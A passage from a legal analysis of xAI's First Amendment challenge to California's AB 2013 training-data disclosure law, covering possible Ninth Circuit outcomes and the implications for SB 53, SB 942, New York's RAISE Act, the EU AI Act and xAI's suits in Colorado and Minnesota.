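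xAI can reply that investors have money at stake, while many people use chatbots for free. It could also compare its sources to Scope 3, because other people wrote the web pages and books that its models learned from. I would expect this to be a tempting argument, but a developer chooses its datasets, copies them and keeps them on its own servers.

 It doesn't have to ask a farmer about cows.

The comparison works better for the small company that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model. If AB 2013 required that company to describe the original model's training data, it would have to get the facts from another firm or guess, much as the supermarket would with its suppliers' emissions. This gives courts another reason to read the law as covering only the data a developer itself used.

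xAI can compare SB 261 to AB 2013's topics about purpose, since both require explanations. Under AB 2013, though, a developer explains a choice it has already made, usually for technical reasons, whereas SB 261 required companies to predict how politics and the climate would affect them. xAI may also point out that companies had to post SB 261 reports on their own websites, as developers do with AB 2013 summaries. But accounts of Nguyen's reasoning attribute SB 261's failure to what companies had to write, not where they had to post it.

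The climate ruling hurts California most on the question of evidence. The business groups sued in 2024, so the state had time to assemble studies and a statement from CalPERS, the state's largest pension fund, that it uses climate information when it invests. Bernal had no comparable record about the summaries. Nguyen rejected the argument about misleading speech, which shows that the court will not accept an asserted benefit without support, even under intermediate scrutiny.

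Wright's order in the climate case also supports xAI on the burden of proof. He wrote that the burden "shifts to the government" once a challenger has a colourable free speech claim.

The cost comparison favours the state. U-Haul's chairman estimated that complying with both climate laws would cost the company at least $3 million a year. Part of that estimate covered requirements the court has now blocked, but summarising training data is still far less work than measuring the emissions of a fleet of lorries.

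### The possible outcomes

| Decision | xAI's duty to publish | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold Bernal's order | Continues | The case resumes before Bernal |
| Send the motion back | Continues, unless the panel suspends it | Bernal decides again under corrected rules |
| Block some topics | Continues for the others | The parties litigate the rest |
| Order a full injunction | California can't enforce it against xAI for now | California can still defend the law at trial |

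If the panel upholds the order, its reasons will matter almost as much as the result. If it agreed with Bernal that the record contains too little evidence, xAI could return with more about its datasets and about how little consumers learn from the summaries. Much of that evidence would no longer matter if the panel held that *Zauderer* applied.

xAI could benefit even if the panel only sent the motion back to the district court. If the panel held that Bernal had put the burden of proof on the wrong side, his doubts would become a reason to grant the injunction, unless the state offered stronger support than common sense.

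The climate ruling makes a partial injunction easier to imagine, because Nguyen assessed each reporting requirement separately. A panel could block the topics about purpose and leave those about dates, sizes and licences in force. If it blocked a topic for everyone, it would also have to consider whether the Legislature would have wanted the rest of the law without it, though the twelve items on the law's list are fairly easy to separate.

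A full injunction would protect only xAI. Other developers, such as OpenAI and Pepperleaf, would still have to publish their training data disclosures, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal courts probably can't issue injunctions broader than the plaintiff needs. But a ruling that the law probably violates free speech would give those developers a strong basis for their own lawsuits, and California might not want to defend against each one. After X Corp. won its appeal over the social media law, the state settled and agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting requirements.

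Even if xAI gets an injunction, it would be wise to leave its existing summary online. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a state can seek penalties for what a company did under a preliminary injunction that a court later lifts, though justices disagreed about this in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982). xAI would also gain little by deleting its December disclosure, since it says the disclosure contains no secrets.

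The panel could also postpone its decision. It might wait to see whether the Supreme Court takes the Oregon drug price case, or ask the California Supreme Court what AB 2013 means, such as whether the phrase "sources or owners" requires developers to give names. Either could add many months, and the duty to publish would presumably continue in the meantime.

Appeals judges have no deadline for ruling. The panel in the climate disclosure case heard argument on 9 January and ruled ten months later, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). At that pace, xAI would get a ruling in September 2027, though CAIDP expected one before the end of 2026. A win for xAI would not normally take effect at once, because the court usually waits at least three weeks before returning a case to the trial judge, to leave time for a request for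 rehearing.

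## What does the case mean for other AI disclosure laws?

AB 2013 is a modest law, but whatever the Ninth Circuit decides about compelled speech will also apply to other laws that make companies publish information. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* gives the most alarming account, arguing that a broad free speech ruling for xAI could undermine California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and put nearly any disclosure law at risk, whether or not it concerns AI.

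### How far a broad ruling could reach

In its complaint, xAI asked for the lenient *Zauderer* test to be limited to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising or, alternatively, to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. Sokhansanj warns that these limits could also constrain common disclosure rules in finance, the environment, and health and safety.

Suppose a city required restaurants to print calorie counts beside their prices. The counts would be closely tied to a sale but wouldn't correct a misleading advertisement. Under the advertising limit, the city would have to defend the requirement under *Central Hudson*, with evidence that it helps. If courts also narrowed commercial speech to proposals for a sale, a law requiring factories to publicly report the chemicals they release into rivers could face strict scrutiny, because those reports aren't part of any sale.

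Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have applied *Zauderer* to cigarette warnings and to a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares. The Supreme Court recently declined a chance to narrow the test in litigation over graphic cigarette warnings.

California could also win in a way that makes disclosure laws harder to defend. If *Central Hudson* is the right test, a state may need studies showing that a disclosure works, as California had for part of its climate law. Legislators often require disclosure because they don't know much about an industry, so they rarely have such studies in advance. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably".

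### Why the ruling may be narrower

The three judges can't simply adopt xAI's limits, because earlier Ninth Circuit decisions bind them. The court held in 2019 that *Zauderer* isn't limited to preventing deception, and in the Oregon drug price case that commercial speech includes more than proposals for a sale. The climate ruling, which came out months after Transformer's article, also weighs against xAI's limits.

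The panel could still make other AI disclosure laws somewhat harder to defend by distinguishing the earlier cases. If it held that the summaries aren't commercial speech because training data is too remote from a customer's decision, companies would use that reasoning against safety disclosures, many of which are even more remote.

It could also leave *Zauderer* undecided, as Judges Koh and Nguyen did, and uphold Bernal's order because the evidence is thin. Transformer says that a win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other laws less, which seems right. A vagueness ruling about "high-level summary" would mostly affect laws that use that phrase.

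California's allies doubt that xAI will win. Rashkovich thinks the courts are likely to favour the state. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the same brief, put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low". Campaigners have an incentive to exaggerate threats, which makes their low estimate more credible than the headline.

### SB 53's safety disclosures

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

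These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as giving expert-level help with biological weapons or evading human control.

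When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report giving the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The product facts are the easiest part to defend. A seller would normally tell customers which languages a chatbot supports, so even Judge Bea, who dissented in the Oregon case, might treat that disclosure as commercial speech. The requirement to report incidents also has some protection, because Koh doubted that courts should start with strict scrutiny when a company reports to the government. But X Corp.'s reports also went to the state, and that did not save the social media law.

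The risk assessments are more open to legal challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a Ninth Circuit ruling that blocked a California requirement for online businesses to report on the risks their products posed to children. The court held that the reports were not commercial speech because businesses had to "opine" on harmful content. Nguyen's objection to making companies predict climate risks could also apply, since assessing catastrophic risk is partly prediction and California chose which catastrophes companies must assess.

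A court could separate the facts in an assessment from the judgements. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 41 of 100 difficult virology questions correctly, which is a fact about its product. If it adds that the remaining risk is acceptable, it is giving an opinion on a question that many people dispute.

SB 53 also has a better chance than AB 2013 of surviving strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest. California would still have to explain why the assessments need to be public, when it could ask for them in confidence. The importance of the aim doesn't make the speech commercial, since most of the people an engineered virus might kill are not consumers deciding which chatbot to use.

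SB 53 is much safer from trade secret claims because developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the state must leave them out of its own public reports. Sokhansanj calls these provisions a "safety valve", though a developer that redacts too much will leave readers with little information.

### SB 942's hidden marks

SB 942 concerns what AI systems produce. It took effect on 2 August 2026, although *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) gives 1 August. State Senator Josh Becker had worked with European lawmakers on the rules. Some companies appeared not to be ready two weeks later, judging by the headline of Gonzalez's *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (2026).

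Newsom signed a rewrite, SB 1000, on 30 September, and it took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), providers must still embed a hidden mark in images, video and audio, where technically feasible. The mark contains the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free tool that reads it.

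SB 1000 dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label as well. It also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so a programmer with forty users now has the same basic duty as Google.

These marks contain plain facts about a company's own product, so they would do well under Nguyen's approach. But they can protect people who aren't buying anything from the company. If a tenant generates a picture of a flooded kitchen and sends it to her landlord, the mark protects the landlord. A rule limited to proposals for a sale would therefore fit SB 942 badly.

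California could reply that the marks prevent deception, which was the original purpose of *Zauderer*. But in that case the advertiser was misleading people, and here the tenant is. A court might instead decide that a machine-readable mark is barely the company's speech.

### The RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers don't have to comply until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

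The amended law copies SB 53's framework and release reports almost entirely. It is stricter in that developers must generally report incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Cooley notes that the law also adds a requirement that large developers file a statement identifying certain owners and help pay for the regulator before they can operate a frontier model in New York. Wiley notes that developers may redact trade secrets from their release reports if they justify the redactions and keep records.

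New York also removed two provisions from the original law, an annual independent audit and a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law now consists mostly of duties to publish and report. Legislators often choose disclosure rules because they are less restrictive than bans, but such rules are also the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge.

A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind the federal courts in New York, which are under the Second Circuit. That court's precedents are fairly good for New York. In 2001 it applied *Zauderer* to uphold Vermont's labeling requirement for light bulbs containing mercury, although Vermont wasn't trying to correct deception. A Supreme Court ruling in the Oregon case would be a bigger concern for New York.

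The table shows which test courts would probably apply to each kind of disclosure. The columns for product facts and risk assessments apply to both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

| If the courts held that | Product facts | Risk assessments | SB 942's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* covers factual disclosures about products generally | *Zauderer* | Depends how much judgement they require | *Zauderer* |
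| *Zauderer* covers only misleading advertising | *Central Hudson* | *Central Hudson* or strict scrutiny | *Central Hudson* |
| Commercial speech means only proposals for a sale | Possibly strict scrutiny | Strict scrutiny | Probably strict scrutiny |
| AB 2013 takes trade secrets | Little effect | Little effect, because developers can redact secrets | Little effect |

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, to connect disclosures to products, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. They also suspect that judges are more comfortable with disclosures that explain how a product works than with those implying that it is dangerous. Courts have not adopted that as a rule, but if the suspicion is correct, AB 2013 is one of the AI disclosure laws more likely to survive a legal challenge, and it would be a bad sign for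 SB 53 if courts struck it down.

California has also begun to rely less on companies' own accounts. In September it enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a framework for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An audit raises fewer free speech problems if the company doesn't have to publish the results.

### Europe's version of the training data summary

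The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the broad size of the training data, its sources and some information about how the provider processed the data, including how it respected copyright holders' objections.

The template requires more detail about web data than AB 2013 does. Providers must name the top 10 per cent of the website domains they copied, ranked by the amount of content taken, or the top 5 per cent for smaller firms. They must also name large public datasets, so a developer that relied heavily on LAION-5B could not describe it only as "images from the public web".

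Pepperleaf's recipe model is probably too specialised for the EU rule to apply. If it did apply, the company would have to name about 16 of its 312 websites. A website that supplied 900,000 pages would certainly be among them, but a food blogger with a small site would probably still not find it listed.

The EU is more protective of licensed data. The Act's preamble calls for summaries that are comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. A provider that has licensed works from copyright holders only has to disclose that it did so and for which types of content. The developer with the Harrow & Finch briefs could therefore withhold the publisher's name, which AB 2013 might not allow. California could largely remove xAI's best trade secrets argument by copying the European rule.

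The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the duty began. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with $2,500 per violation in California.

xAI does publish these summaries, including those for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. Grok-4 came out in July 2025, just early enough for the later deadline.

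An American court can't release xAI from its duty under EU law to publish summaries of its training data, so Californians could still read them even if AB 2013 were struck down. The summaries also weaken part of xAI's property claim, because whatever xAI has disclosed in Europe is no longer secret in California. They weaken its speech claim less, because the First Amendment doesn't bind the EU and a company that obeys a foreign law can still object to a similar one at home.

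### xAI's suits in Colorado and Minnesota

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. The law was due to take effect on 30 June. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026), it imposed disclosure and risk-reduction duties on developers of AI systems involved in decisions about education, jobs, financial services, healthcare and housing. xAI argued that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression.

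That argument could help xAI in California. If a model is expression, xAI can compare choosing its training data to editing a newspaper, and a law that made a newspaper publish a summary of its sources would probably face strict scrutiny. California would answer that people also buy Grok as a tool, and that AB 2013 leaves the choice of data to xAI.

According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the federal court has since paused enforcement of the Colorado law, and a compromise bill, SB 26-189, drops the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moves the effective date to January 2027. xAI may therefore get much of what it wanted in Colorado without a ruling on whether AI models are speech.

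The Minnesota case concerns a ban rather than a disclosure requirement. The state's law against "nudification" technology carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation, and legislators approved it by 197 votes to 1. xAI did not dispute the state's interest in stopping people from distributing fake nude images without consent. It argued that the law went much further, covering images whose subjects had consented and body parts that people routinely show in public, as ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) reports. xAI also complained that the law had no safe harbour for companies making good-faith efforts to prevent such images.

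On 4 September, the court refused xAI an injunction against Minnesota's AI nudification ban, finding that the harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). It did not consider whether the company was likely to win. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch. The state's motion to dismiss the case is on hold.

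xAI makes a First Amendment claim in all three cases, and in each it sued a state attorney general before the law took effect. The speech at issue differs. California wants xAI to publish information about Grok, while Minnesota wants to stop Grok from producing certain pictures. Colorado's law combined disclosures with a duty to prevent discrimination. A ruling on what counts as commercial speech would matter to the disclosure part of Colorado's law but very little to Minnesota's ban. The trade secrets claim, so important in California, is not among the claims AI Challenge Watch lists in Minnesota.

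xAI's delay in suing counted against it in Minnesota, where it waited nearly three months. In California it waited 15 months after Newsom signed AB 2013. Bernal based his decision on the merits, but if the Ninth Circuit sent the motion back, California could use that delay against xAI.

### The federal government's position

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, as quoted by Mondaq. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. AB 2013 is an obvious candidate. The White House has also urged Congress to override state AI laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 and AB 2013 remain in force.

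The Justice Department moved to join the Colorado case on 24 April. It was the department's first intervention in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department's claim differed from xAI's speech argument. It alleged that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

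That claim would not work against AB 2013, which doesn't tell developers how their models should treat anyone. The Colorado intervention was the department's first of this kind, so it had not joined the California case by 24 April, and there is no sign that it has joined since. A federal brief supporting xAI on appeal would normally have been due by 21 May, a week after the company's opening brief.

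The federal government has reasons to be careful about xAI's broadest argument. Federal agencies require nutrition labels, cigarette warnings and financial disclosures, and they rely on lenient free speech tests to defend some of these requirements. The Supreme Court has asked for the government's views in the Oregon drug price case, so the government may have to decide whether limiting state disclosure laws is worth the risk to its own.

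A bipartisan group in the House has introduced a federal disclosure bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (Sokhansanj and Arnold). The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for disclosing where the training data for high-impact models comes from, how developers train the models and whether they collect users' data. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which joined an amicus brief for California, expects the xAI case to influence such efforts. Congress can override a state's disclosure law, but the First Amendment limits Congress too, so xAI could bring many of the same arguments against a federal law.
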